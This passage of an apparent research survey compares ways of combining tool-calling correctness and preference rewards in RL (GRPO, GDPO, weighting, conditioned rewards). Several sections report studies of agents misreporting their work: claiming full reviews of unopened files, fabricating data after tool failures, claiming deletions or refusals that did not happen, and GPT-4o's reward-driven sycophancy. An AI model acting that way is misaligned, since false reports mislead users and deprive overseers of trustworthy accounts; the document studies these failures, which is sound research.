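The reasoning version also improved on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, from 13.6% to 23.5%, so a developer watching only tool-calling accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. Training on school mathematics, without tools, also raised hallucination. Yin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is the factor most closely associated with the increase. The two training runs differed only in whether they required written reasoning, but the model trained with it also learned far more of the task, so the two models being compared were not equally skilled.

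The preference training used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Some pairs favoured an honest admission over an invented tool, while others favoured a correct call over an evasive refusal to keep the model from becoming passive. Hallucination fell by about a third, but the model lost nearly half of its earlier gain in task reward.

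One DPO run can't establish that this loss of usefulness is unavoidable, as Yin and colleagues describe it. The larger When2Call model learned to decline without losing accuracy on calls. The two experiments used different models and tests, so When2Call doesn't refute the result, but it shows that the size of the loss depends on how the model is trained. The aims don't conflict either, since nobody who asks about rain wants an invented forecast. The reward was incomplete because it gave credit for calls without checking whether the model could refrain from making them.

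Some requests need no tool because the model already knows the answer, such as whether carbonara contains meat. If the reference includes a search, the tool-calling score would penalise a correct reply given without one. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found an average of 0.93 tool calls on simple school mathematics problems. Models trained with rewards that a rule can verify used tools about 65% more than the open-source models in the comparison, although the study did not compare the same model with and without such training. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) paired 500 queries with and without an unnecessary tool and found that the tool's presence stopped models from answering questions they could otherwise answer. A one-sentence instruction raised the answer rate by up to 45.6 points but also suppressed some necessary calls.

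Needless calls waste time without improving the answer, so a score that rewards them is faulty. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, cut calls by up to 56% on one benchmark with no loss of accuracy. Tool-calling correctness and human preference do differ when a call makes the answer slightly more reliable but slower, because only some users will wait for the extra certainty. Ross and colleagues kept calculation questions out of their test partly because there is no single right answer about whether to make such a call.

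### The user cannot undo the action

A user writes, "Cancel my table on Friday," and the restaurant charges 40 euros for late cancellations. In one rollout, the model cancels immediately, and in another it replies, "Cancelling now will cost you 40 euros. Shall I go ahead?"

If the reference answer is the cancellation call, a model scores 3 for cancelling immediately and −3 for asking the user first. If the score depends only on the state of the booking system at the end of the conversation, both responses score the same when the user says yes, so the model isn't penalized for asking but has no reason to ask. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their own benchmark rewards do not record whether an agent confirms before acting, and they observed agents acting without confirmation after training.

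Whether the user prefers the question depends on what a mistake would cost. If $p$ is the chance that the user would object to the action, $L$ is the harm it would then do and $c$ is the nuisance of answering a question, asking is worthwhile when

$$pL > c$$

If an unwanted cancellation is as bad as fifty needless questions, the model should ask before cancelling whenever the chance that the user would object exceeds 2%. A reference call doesn't show how harmful a mistaken call would be, so a score based on it gives an irreversible cancellation the same weight as a search for opening hours.

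Some of the disagreement comes from faults of this kind, and some comes from users and developers wanting different things. A user who knows about the fee wants the table cancelled and may resent the delay, but the developer may still want a confirmation to protect users who don't know. Users can also say whether they want the agent to check with them first. On *PersonaCUABench* tasks that required an action, agents asked first in 78% of cases, mostly for confirmation, when the user wanted to review the action, and in 16% when the user told them to act.

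Telling the user about an ambiguity after acting does not replace asking first. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on cancellations where a second item also matched the request. In one condition where the cancellation was irreversible, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match after the cancellation had gone through in 63% of the runs in which it acted. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. An annotator who read only the final message could mistake either behavior for care.

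An agent has a better case for acting without asking when the user can undo the action, but only if the user learns what happened in time to undo it. When *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* repeated the test with an action that users could undo, 12 agents went ahead in the same condition. Eleven of them told the user about the problem in at most half of those runs.

A developer can also leave this decision out of the reward. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), developers classify each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible. The system asks the user to approve every action in the "always" class and uses a language model to decide whether to ask about those in the "sometimes" class. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most agent systems instead let users inspect the result at the end, which is too late to avoid a cancellation fee.

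### Several calls would do the job

The user asks for "Trattoria Lucia on Mill Street, Friday, two of us." The reference gives the restaurant as "Trattoria Lucia", and the model writes "Trattoria Lucia, Mill Street". The booking system accepts both, so the user gets the same table and confirmation either way.

The ToolRL formula and ToolRM's labelling rule both give the model's version the same score as the three-argument booking for the wrong day. If the other rollouts in the group match the reference, GRPO will make the harmless variation less likely. There is no reason for the preference reward to differ between the rollouts, so the fault is entirely in the tool score.

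Checking the result removes much of this problem. BFCL does this for its multi-turn tasks. So does τ²-bench, the source of the customer-service tasks that Bao and colleagues used, by comparing the final state of a database with the required one. But a lookup doesn't change the database, so for tasks that only gather information, a developer still has to check what the model found or told the user.

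### The call is right and the message is unhelpful

In the original restaurant example, the user asked for somewhere quiet and the back room was full. Two rollouts make the same correct booking, but one ends with "Status: confirmed" and the other with an explanation that the table is in the main room. Both get a tool score of 3, while the preference reward is higher for the explanation. The two rewards don't conflict here. If every rollout in a group contains the same correct call, all their advantages on the tool reward are zero, so only the preference reward affects which message becomes more likely.

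Human preference and the tool-calling score disagree when the better message requires an extra call. Suppose a third rollout makes the booking, checks whether the back room is free at eight, and offers the later time. The booking call has five arguments and matches the reference exactly, but the additional function name lowers the ToolRL score from 3 to 2.57 and the ToolRM score from 1 to 0, while the curt reply gets full marks under both rules.

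If the lookup is quick and free, the penalty is a mistake, because the reference omits a step that helped with the request. If the developer pays for each lookup or the user is in a hurry, the tool-calling score and human preference serve different aims, and an auxiliary reward for fewer calls would reflect that difference more accurately than an incomplete reference.

### The message reports a success that never happened

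When people prefer a response that the tool-calling score marks down, the preference score is usually the one at fault. For example, a user asks to cancel a restaurant booking for Friday. One rollout never sends the cancellation but writes, "All done, I've cancelled your table and there's no charge." Another sends the correct call, receives an error, and tells the user that the booking still stands and that they should phone the restaurant. The honest rollout gets the higher tool-calling score, but the false one may get the higher preference score if that score is based only on the messages.

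A user who prefers a response that falsely says a restaurant booking was cancelled will change their mind when the restaurant charges for the empty table. The tool-calling score rewards what this user wants, while the preference score misses the error because the judge lacked the evidence to detect it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' own accounts of failures, found that 10.3% of the reports described an agent that misrepresented what it had done.

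False reports are common in current systems. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files that fit easily within each model's context window. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

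In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated how much of the task the agent had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed its changes to a different place from the one the user asked about. In a plainer case from *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its query allowance during an email cleanup and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

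Sometimes the tool score also doesn't reflect the falsehood. Suppose the model sends a perfect request for the amount of a cancellation fee, and the restaurant's system returns a success code with the figure blacked out. A reference-based score gives 3 both to a rollout that reports the problem and to one that makes up a fee. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) studied such cases by forcing a valid call and returning unusable data. On 688 requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash made up a value, passed on an unusable one, or gave a false reason for not answering in 14.1% of responses.

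The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported the failure. It was 0% when the returned data carried an error status and 45.3% when the data carried a success status with the value redacted. Requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked cut the overall rate to 0.87%. A tool-correctness reward could also check for that statement, although Sethi and colleagues tested the requirement only as an instruction and trained no models.

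None of this work shows that preference rewards caused the false reports, because the teams tested finished models without varying their training. The best-documented case of a preference signal pushing a model towards pleasing answers in ordinary conversation is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, for which OpenAI had added a reward based on users' ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI says that changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed, and that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

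The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the error to too much weight on short-term feedback. A user who clicks thumbs-up on a false cancellation notice would give this kind of feedback. The episode makes that danger plausible for tool use but does not measure it, and OpenAI did not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

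### People usually want the task done

Despite these cases, the two rewards mostly agree, because most people who ask for a table want to get one. A more accurate call usually leads to a better outcome and gives the model something true and useful to report. Reward models trained on general preference data already tend to favor correct calls. In the ToolRM comparison, the Skywork model picked the correct response in 92% of pairs that required several calls at once. Its accuracy was far lower on multi-turn tasks, where the quality of a call is harder to judge from the text.

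The experiments on asking and declining are also evidence against a deep conflict between tool-calling correctness and human preference. Most of the disagreements arise because the reference answers omit a legitimate question, refusal or alternative call, or because the judges didn't see what the tool did. Better references and better-informed judges would remove them. The remaining disagreements would be about interruption, waiting time and cost, where users differ from one another as much as from any score.

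It is still unknown how often people would prefer a response that an accurate tool-calling score marks down. Ross and colleagues and Yin and colleagues constructed the answers they treated as preferred, Bao and colleagues used simulated users, and Smyth and colleagues used a language model to classify the reports. Answering the question would require people to compare responses twice, first with the tool calls and their results visible and then with only the messages.

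## Why does adding the two rewards not give the balance the weights suggest?

Faulty scores explain much of the disagreement between tool calling and human preference, but combining the scores can upset the balance even when each works as intended. Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, because the weights multiply raw points and GRPO's advantages depend on how far those points differ among the rollouts for one prompt. If both weights are 1, a reward that varies by several points will outweigh one that varies by a few tenths.

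This problem did not appear in the first restaurant example because both rewards ran from 0 to 1. The ToolRL correctness reward runs from −3 to 3, so adding it to a preference score between 0 and 1 gives a very different balance.

### Adding first

The numbers in this example are invented. Rollouts A and B make the correct booking call, while C and D call the wrong function with arguments that match nothing in the reference. The preference reward depends only on the messages and is highest for C's cheerful confirmation.

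| Rollout | Correctness | Preference | Sum | Sum minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right call, curt message | 3 | 0.2 | 3.2 | +2.7 | +0.96 |
| B: right call, better message | 3 | 0.4 | 3.4 | +2.9 | +1.03 |
| C: wrong call, well-liked message | −3 | 0.9 | −2.1 | −2.6 | −0.93 |
| D: wrong call, average message | −3 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −3.0 | −1.07 |

The sums have a mean of 0.5. Their population standard deviation, which divides the squared differences by the number of rollouts, is

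$$\sqrt{\frac{2.7^2 + 2.9^2 + (-2.6)^2 + (-3.0)^2}{4}} = 2.80$$

Dividing each difference by 2.80 gives the last column. Training encourages A and B almost equally, although B's message scored twice as high, and it discourages C nearly as much as D.

To see how much each reward contributes, the GRPO advantage can be rewritten in terms of the advantages that the two rewards would produce alone:

$$A_i = \frac{w_{\text{tool}}\,\sigma_{\text{tool}}}{\sigma_{\text{sum}}}\,A_i^{\text{tool}} + \frac{w_{\text{pref}}\,\sigma_{\text{pref}}}{\sigma_{\text{sum}}}\,A_i^{\text{pref}}$$

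Each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation within the group, and $\sigma_{\text{sum}}$ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum. Here the standard deviation is 3 for the correctness scores and 0.255 for the preference scores. With both weights at 1, the multipliers are 1.07 for correctness and 0.09 for preference, so correctness has almost twelve times the influence. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes the same effect, in which the reward with the higher variance dominates the sum by exactly the ratio of the standard deviations.

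This ratio depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If the developer recorded the same preference scores as percentages, from 0 to 100, the four sums would be 23, 43, 87 and 47, and the advantages would be −1.16, −0.30, +1.59 and −0.13. Training would then strongly encourage C, the wrong call, and discourage both correct ones.

The balance also shifts from prompt to prompt. Suppose all four rollouts send the correct call and keep their preference scores. Their correctness rewards are then equal, and GRPO's advantages become −1.18, −0.39, +1.57 and 0. A preference weight of 0.1 gives the same advantages as a weight of 10, because the weight scales both the reward differences and the standard deviation that GRPO divides them by. Preference has a multiplier of 0.09 in the first group and 1 in this one, and both groups could belong to the same training batch.

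*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports such a cancellation in language-model agents trained with an extra reward for prediction at each step. Changing that reward's coefficient over a tenfold range produced no trend in the size of the resulting advantages, and training collapsed at every setting. The coefficient dropped out for the same reason, although the software normalised over single steps instead of whole rollouts.

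Adding the two rewards on their original scales might be acceptable to a developer who puts correctness first. The sum favours correct calls when rollouts differ in correctness, and better messages when they don't. But this priority comes from the ranges of the two scores, not from the weights, which are both 1.

### Normalising first

GDPO normalises the rewards separately before adding them. The correctness scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, so they become +1 or −1. The preference scores have a mean of 0.5, and the differences of −0.3, −0.1, +0.4 and 0 have a standard deviation of

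$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.4^2 + 0^2}{4}} = 0.255$$

| Rollout | Correctness advantage | Preference advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right call, curt message | +1.00 | −1.18 | −0.18 |
| B: right call, better message | +1.00 | −0.39 | +0.61 |
| C: wrong call, well-liked message | −1.00 | +1.57 | +0.57 |
| D: wrong call, average message | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

Training now encourages C almost as much as B and mildly discourages A, even though A is a correct booking. Both weights are still 1, but the preference reward, which hardly mattered before, now outweighs the correctness reward.

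Dividing by the standard deviation is an improvement, because recording the preference scores as percentages would no longer change anything. But it also determines how much a point of each reward counts. In this group, 0.255 points of preference count as much as 3 points of correctness. A wholly wrong call is 6 points below a perfect one, or two standard deviations. C's message scored 0.7 points above A's, or about 2.7 standard deviations, so C comes out ahead.

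A developer might accept that rate for this prompt, but the rate will be different for the next prompt. Suppose the four messages had been nearly equal in quality, with preference scores of 0.47, 0.49, 0.54 and 0.50. The differences from the mean and the standard deviation would all be a tenth of what they were, so the advantages would not change. If these were Bradley-Terry scores, about 67% of people would prefer C's message to A's in the original group and about 52% in the new one, yet GDPO would encourage the wrong call equally in both.

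He and colleagues similarly argue that once a model has nearly mastered one reward, the small differences that remain are mostly noise, and normalising each reward separately scales this noise up to match the differences in the other reward. In an example they invented, fluctuations of ±0.05 in one reward become advantages of ±1.41, nearly as large as the 1.73 for a real improvement on the other. The rollout with the real improvement then ranks below one with a lucky fluctuation, whereas GRPO ranks the two correctly. But noise can also mislead GRPO, which uses the plain sum. In a second example, noise in a nearly mastered reward is as large in raw points as the first progress on a harder one, and GRPO gives its highest advantage to a rollout that was only lucky.

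The idea of equalising the rewards predates GDPO. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that GRPO can improve one objective at the expense of the others, and proposed reweighting the rewards by their variances so that all contribute evenly. The paper says this removes the need to tune the scales by hand, and the reweighting does correct for the rewards' different units. But making the rewards contribute evenly is still a choice about priorities, and few developers would make it if they had to decide how many pleasing messages make up for one failed booking.

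Unlike separate normalisation, GRPO on the sum always ranks the rollouts in each group by the weighted total the developer specified. GDPO, which normalises the rewards separately, ranks C above A, although A's total is 3.2 and C's is −2.1.

### The collapse argument

Liu, Dong and colleagues proposed GDPO for a different reason. They argue that adding rewards before normalising throws away information, and they illustrate this with groups of two rollouts and two rewards that each pay 0 or 1. In one group, the rollouts have totals of 0 and 1. In another, they have totals of 0 and 2. GRPO gives both groups the advantages −0.7071 and +0.7071, although the better rollout earned one reward in the first group and both in the second. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts. The population version gives −1 and +1 for both groups.)

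Totals of 1 and 2 also produce these advantages, and any tie produces zeros, so the six possible pairs of totals give only two outcomes. Normalising each reward before adding them gives (0, 1) and (0, 2) different advantages. In the first group, the rollouts differ on one reward and tie on the other, so their advantages are −0.7071 and +0.7071. In the second, they differ on both rewards, so their summed advantages are −1.4142 and +1.4142. Training then pushes twice as hard toward a rollout that is better on both rewards, which seems sensible.

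The arithmetic is right, but dividing by the standard deviation causes the collapse, even with a single reward. In a group of two, scores of 0 and 0.5 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1. GDPO still divides each reward by its standard deviation, so its advantages reflect that both rewards favour a rollout, but not by how much. For example, two calls that score 3 and 1.8 get the same correctness advantages as two that score 3 and −3.

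Liu, Dong and colleagues also give an example with three rollouts where they write that GDPO would yield non-zero advantages, but its combined advantages are all zero. One reward is 1, 1 and 0, and the other is 0, 0 and 1, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO's advantages are about +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41 for the first reward and the exact opposite for the second, so they also sum to zero for every rollout. With two equally weighted rewards, this happens whenever all the totals in a group tie, because one reward must then fall by exactly as much as the other rises.

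GDPO can still distinguish between two rollouts with the same total when others in the group have different totals. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that GRPO cannot. Whether an algorithm should distinguish between them depends on what the developer meant by the weights. A correct call with a message scored 0 has a total of 3. The five-argument booking for the wrong day has a correctness reward of 2.14, so it reaches the same total if its message scores about 0.86. If the developer meant the weights literally, these two rollouts are equally good. Separate normalisation would favour whichever did better on the reward with the smaller spread, which on these scales is likely to be the wrong-day booking.

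As further evidence, Liu, Dong and colleagues count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO can produce more than GRPO, and the gap grows with the number of rollouts or rewards. But more distinct advantages don't guarantee that training encourages the right responses. In the four-response example, both methods give each response a different advantage, yet they differ in whether they encourage A and C.

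### GDPO's formulas

For rollout $j$ of prompt $i$, GDPO first normalises each reward $k$ within the group of $G$ rollouts:

$$A_k^{(i,j)} = \frac{r_k^{(i,j)} - \mathrm{mean}\big(r_k^{(i,1)}, \dots, r_k^{(i,G)}\big)}{\mathrm{std}\big(r_k^{(i,1)}, \dots, r_k^{(i,G)}\big)}$$

It then adds the results, using whatever weights the developer has chosen:

$$A_{\text{sum}}^{(i,j)} = \sum_{k} w_k\,A_k^{(i,j)}$$

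The last step normalises these sums over all the rollouts for all the prompts in the batch:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{sum}}^{(i,j)} = \frac{A_{\text{sum}}^{(i,j)} - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A_{\text{sum}})}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A_{\text{sum}}) + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant, as in GRPO. The batch step stops the advantages from growing with the number of rewards, and Liu, Dong and colleagues found that runs without it occasionally failed to converge.

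The batch step can't restore the balance between correctness and preference because it only divides every advantage by the same number. Subtracting the batch mean changes nothing, since the advantages in each group already average zero. If the four responses were the whole batch, the divisor would be 0.657 and the final advantages would be −0.27, +0.93, +0.87 and −1.52, so A would still be negative and C still positive. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a different divisor for this stage and notes that using it can amount to rescaling every advantage by the same factor.

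That scale does affect how far the model moves in each update. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that GDPO can differ from GRPO even with a single reward. If only $M$ of the $B$ groups in a batch contain any variation, GDPO's batch step multiplies GRPO's advantages by $\sqrt{B/M}$. In a batch of 512 prompts where the rollouts differ for only 128, the advantages double. GDPO therefore differs from GRPO in two ways, and we can't tell from a comparison between them which one caused a gain.

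### The tool-calling experiment

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on the ToolRL training set with two Qwen2.5 models. They trained each model for 100 steps and averaged five runs. The rewards were tool correctness and format, not human preference. For the smaller model, they also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, because that version assigns different advantages to reward totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2).

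| Model and method | BFCL-v3, live | Non-live | Multi-turn | Average | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 50.63% | 37.87% | 2.04% | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without standard deviation | 47.19% | 39.11% | 1.47% | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 55.36% | 40.58% | 2.50% | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, GRPO | 69.23% | 45.24% | 3.14% | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 71.22% | 46.79% | 4.59% | 40.87% | 82.23% |

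GDPO did better on every measure, with average accuracy 2.6 points higher for the smaller model and 1.7 points higher for the larger. The published training curves show the spread between runs, but the benchmark results are given only as averages, so it is hard to judge how reliable these gaps are. GRPO was also not run with the batch step added, which could have shown how much of the gain came from normalising the rewards separately.

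Without dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO reached a correctness reward similar to GDPO's, but the trained model used the required format 0% of the time, compared with 4.74% for the untrained model. Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest that removing this division can make training unstable. The different scales of the two rewards may also have contributed. When the rollouts in a group tie on correctness and one of four has the right format, ordinary GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of 1.73. Without the division, it gets 0.75, while a group with two perfect and two wholly wrong calls has advantages of +3 and −3. The format signal could easily get lost among such large correctness advantages, although nobody tested this explanation.

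A training curve from He and colleagues fits the same account. In their ordinary GRPO run on this task, the format reward stayed near zero while correctness was rising and started climbing rapidly only after correctness had levelled off, around step 25 to 30. This is roughly what we would expect if correctness dominates the sum until differences in correctness shrink.

These results don't show that GDPO would balance correct calls against pleasing messages. The format and correctness rewards mostly agree, because a malformed call gets the minimum correctness score in this kind of training, as Liu, Liu and colleagues describe in *GD2PO*. Giving format more influence therefore does little harm to correctness. But preference can favour a response with the wrong call, like C, so giving preference more influence can make the calls worse.

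GDPO's other experiments use rewards that conflict more. In mathematics, Liu, Dong and colleagues combined a reward for correct answers with one for staying within a length limit, and compared GDPO with GRPO on three models and five benchmarks. GDPO kept more responses within the limit in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. The paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO" therefore holds for length but is too strong for accuracy.

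### GDPO as a baseline in later papers

Other teams soon used GRPO and GDPO as baselines for their own methods. They had a motive to beat both but little reason to favor one over the other, so their results are a useful check. One team, He and colleagues, repeated the GDPO experiment with the same models, data and rewards, but on a newer version of BFCL. Liu, Liu and colleagues used API-Bank and a reward for longer reasoning, with and without the format reward. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, tested newer models with rewards for accuracy, format and length. The table gives tool-calling accuracy, with standard deviations where the papers report them.

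| Source and rewards | Model | Benchmark | GRPO | GDPO | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Dong and colleagues: correctness, format | Qwen2.5 1.5B | BFCL-v3 | 30.18% | **32.81%** | Not given, five runs |
| Same | Qwen2.5 3B | BFCL-v3 | 39.20% | **40.87%** | Not given, five runs |
| He and colleagues: correctness, format | Qwen2.5 1.5B | BFCL-v4 | 32.55% | **33.82%** | Not given, four evaluations |
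| Same | Qwen2.5 3B | BFCL-v4 | **36.27%** | 35.58% | Not given, four evaluations |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues: correctness, length | Qwen2.5 1.5B | API-Bank | **51.46%** | 50.89% | ±3.24 and ±6.37 |
| Same | Qwen2.5 3B | API-Bank | 61.24% | **61.57%** | ±1.02 and ±1.96 |
| Same | Llama 3.1 8B | API-Bank | **57.05%** | 55.44% | ±3.06 and ±2.01 |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues: correctness, format, length | Qwen2.5 1.5B | API-Bank | 47.77% | **55.34%** | ±7.95 and ±2.63 |
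| Same | Qwen2.5 3B | API-Bank | 60.37% | **60.50%** | ±3.11 and ±3.11 |
| Same | Llama 3.1 8B | API-Bank | 56.92% | **60.70%** | ±1.99 and ±2.01 |
| Mao and colleagues: accuracy, format, length | Qwen3 8B | ToolRL evaluation | 68.61% | **68.89%** | Not given |
| Same | Qwen3 4B | ToolRL evaluation | **65.70%** | 64.60% | Not given |
| Same | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | ToolRL evaluation | 30.58% | **33.77%** | Not given |
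| Same | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | ToolRL evaluation | 9.38% | 9.38% | Not given |

Across the three later papers, GDPO was more accurate in seven of the twelve comparisons and GRPO in four, with one tie. One of GDPO's wins was on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where it scored the same as the untrained model on every measure in the paper and came out ahead only because GRPO had made the model worse. Neither method changed the smaller DeepSeek model. Mao and colleagues attribute the results on these two models to a lack of useful reward, and no method of normalising can help when every rollout earns the same score.

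In the closest repetition of the original experiment, GDPO scored higher with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the result reversed with the 3-billion one. There, GRPO led by only 0.7 points, though it was ahead on live, non-live and multi-turn tasks. He and colleagues averaged the scores from four evaluation runs, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the noise from one training run to the next. Their result weakens the claim that GDPO is consistently better, but does not show that GRPO is better for larger models.

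Most of the gaps between GRPO and GDPO on API-Bank are smaller than the variation in their results. With only the correctness and length rewards, GRPO leads by 1.6 points on Llama, where the two methods' standard deviations are 3.1 and 2.0, and by 0.6 points on the small Qwen model, where GDPO's results vary by 6.4. The most reliable difference in the table is GDPO's 3.8-point lead on Llama with three rewards, where each method's standard deviation is about 2. GDPO's 7.6-point lead on the small Qwen model is larger but less reliable, because GRPO's results there vary by almost 8 points.

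Results with three rewards are mixed. The *GD2PO* results on API-Bank somewhat favor GDPO, but Mao and colleagues found GRPO ahead on one Qwen3 model and nearly level on the other. Adding more rewards also creates a problem for GDPO, because with equal weights each one contributes as much to the sum as correctness does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of annotated training logs, describes a plain GDPO run with five rewards that failed, and attributes the failure to dilution of the correctness signal. None of the three modified versions of GDPO in the book beat the baseline, which added the scores but gave the auxiliary rewards only when the answer was correct. One of the three ran out of memory, so its failure is not evidence against the method.

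Outside tool calling, *Two is better than one* gives clearer support for normalising the rewards separately. In a direct comparison on school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 1.5B reached a peak score of 73.0% with separate normalisation and 69.4% with the rewards added first.

Three comparisons used rewards closer to human preference, and GDPO did at least as well as GRPO in all of them. He and colleagues had a language model score the Reddit summaries for quality and conciseness, and report a combined 18.80 out of 20 for GDPO and 18.20 for GRPO. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained models on learned scores for usefulness and harmlessness and averaged the two. GDPO and GRPO scored about the same on Llama 3.2 3B, at 5.760 and 5.756, and GDPO scored higher on Qwen2.5 7B, at 5.600 to GRPO's 5.425. In each comparison, the same kind of scorer provided both the training reward and the final grade, and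 neither paper gives the spread for these results.

In those runs, both rewards scored the text of the response on similar scales, so neither outweighed the other just because of its range, as a correctness score from −3 to 3 does a preference score from 0 to 1. Those runs also involved no tool calls, and the tool-calling runs in the table had no preference reward. None of the runs could therefore produce the conflict raised by a response like C, which has a wrong call and a message that people like.

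## Can changing the weights or the order of the rewards restore the balance?

The simplest way to fix the four-response example is to give correctness a larger weight. With both weights at 1, GDPO encouraged C, the wrong call with a well-liked message, and discouraged A, the correct call with a curt one. A correctness weight of 1.6 reverses both effects, but a weight that works for one group can be too small for another. Suppose only one of four calls is correct and the only good message comes with a wrong call. That wrong call has an advantage of −0.58 on correctness and +1.73 on preference, so training encourages it unless the correctness weight is at least 3. If each call is scored only as right or wrong, the worst case in a group of $G$ rollouts needs a weight above $G - 1$ to discourage the wrong call, which is 15 for a group of 16.

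A weight of 15 on correctness would leave preference with very little influence. Even in groups where every call is correct and only the messages differ, GDPO's batch step would shrink the preference advantages, because it divides them by a spread that includes the much larger correctness advantages from other groups.

### Lowering the weight of the easier reward

In their mathematics runs, Liu, Dong and colleagues tested how well weights express a priority between rewards. They kept the weight on correct answers at 1 and lowered the weight on staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of competition problems, their 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit in 85.6% of responses before training. GDPO training with equal weights cut this to 0.2%. Length weights of 0.75 and 0.5 gave 1.5% and 0.8%, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised the rate, to 3.9%. Accuracy after training stayed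 between 53.1% and 54.7%, slightly below the 55.4% before training.

They attribute this to difficulty, because a model can learn to write less much sooner than it can learn to solve harder problems. In their run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 of the 500 steps, while correctness fell at first. Any positive length weight pushes the model towards shorter responses until nearly all of them fit the limit. With GRPO, the length weight also cancels out on any problem where all 16 answers are wrong, because only the length reward then varies.

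This result may not carry over to a learned preference reward, because both rewards in this sweep came from rules. The length reward provides almost no further signal once nearly every response earns the maximum. A learned preference score has no such maximum, so lowering its weight might have a more visible effect, but the model would also have longer to find features that the reward model scores too highly.

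### A balance that no weighted sum selects

Even if training always found the best model for the chosen weights, some balances would remain out of reach. Suppose only three models are possible, with these invented scores:

| Model | Tool calling | Preference | Sum, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum, weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 40 | 75 | 65 | 55 |
| Y | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
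| Z | 40 | 90 | 55 | 65 | 75 |

No model dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. Yet Y never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. It comes closest with equal weights, where it loses by three points. If Y scored 70 on both measures, it would win whenever the tool weight was between 0.4 and 0.6. With its actual score of 62 on both, it lies below the straight line between X and Z, which makes the front non-convex. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, give this limitation of fixed weights as one reason to change the weights during training.

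It is less clear how much a developer loses by missing Y. Serving half of all requests with X and half with Z would average 65 on both measures, which beats Y. A single language model could in principle do the same, since it samples its responses. But half of the users would get a model with 40% tool-calling accuracy. A developer who needs every user to get reasonable service might still choose Y, and would need a reward other than a weighted sum to find it. For example, using the lower of the two scores as the reward would give Y 62 and the others 40.

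### Paying for preference only after a correct call

A conditioned reward is another way to avoid a plain sum. It pays one reward only if a more important reward has reached a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde{r}_{\text{pref}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{pref}} & \text{if } r_{\text{tool}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested this rule on mathematics by giving the length reward only for correct answers. Each table cell shows AIME accuracy, followed by the share of responses over the limit.

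| Length weight | GRPO, ordinary | GDPO, ordinary | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

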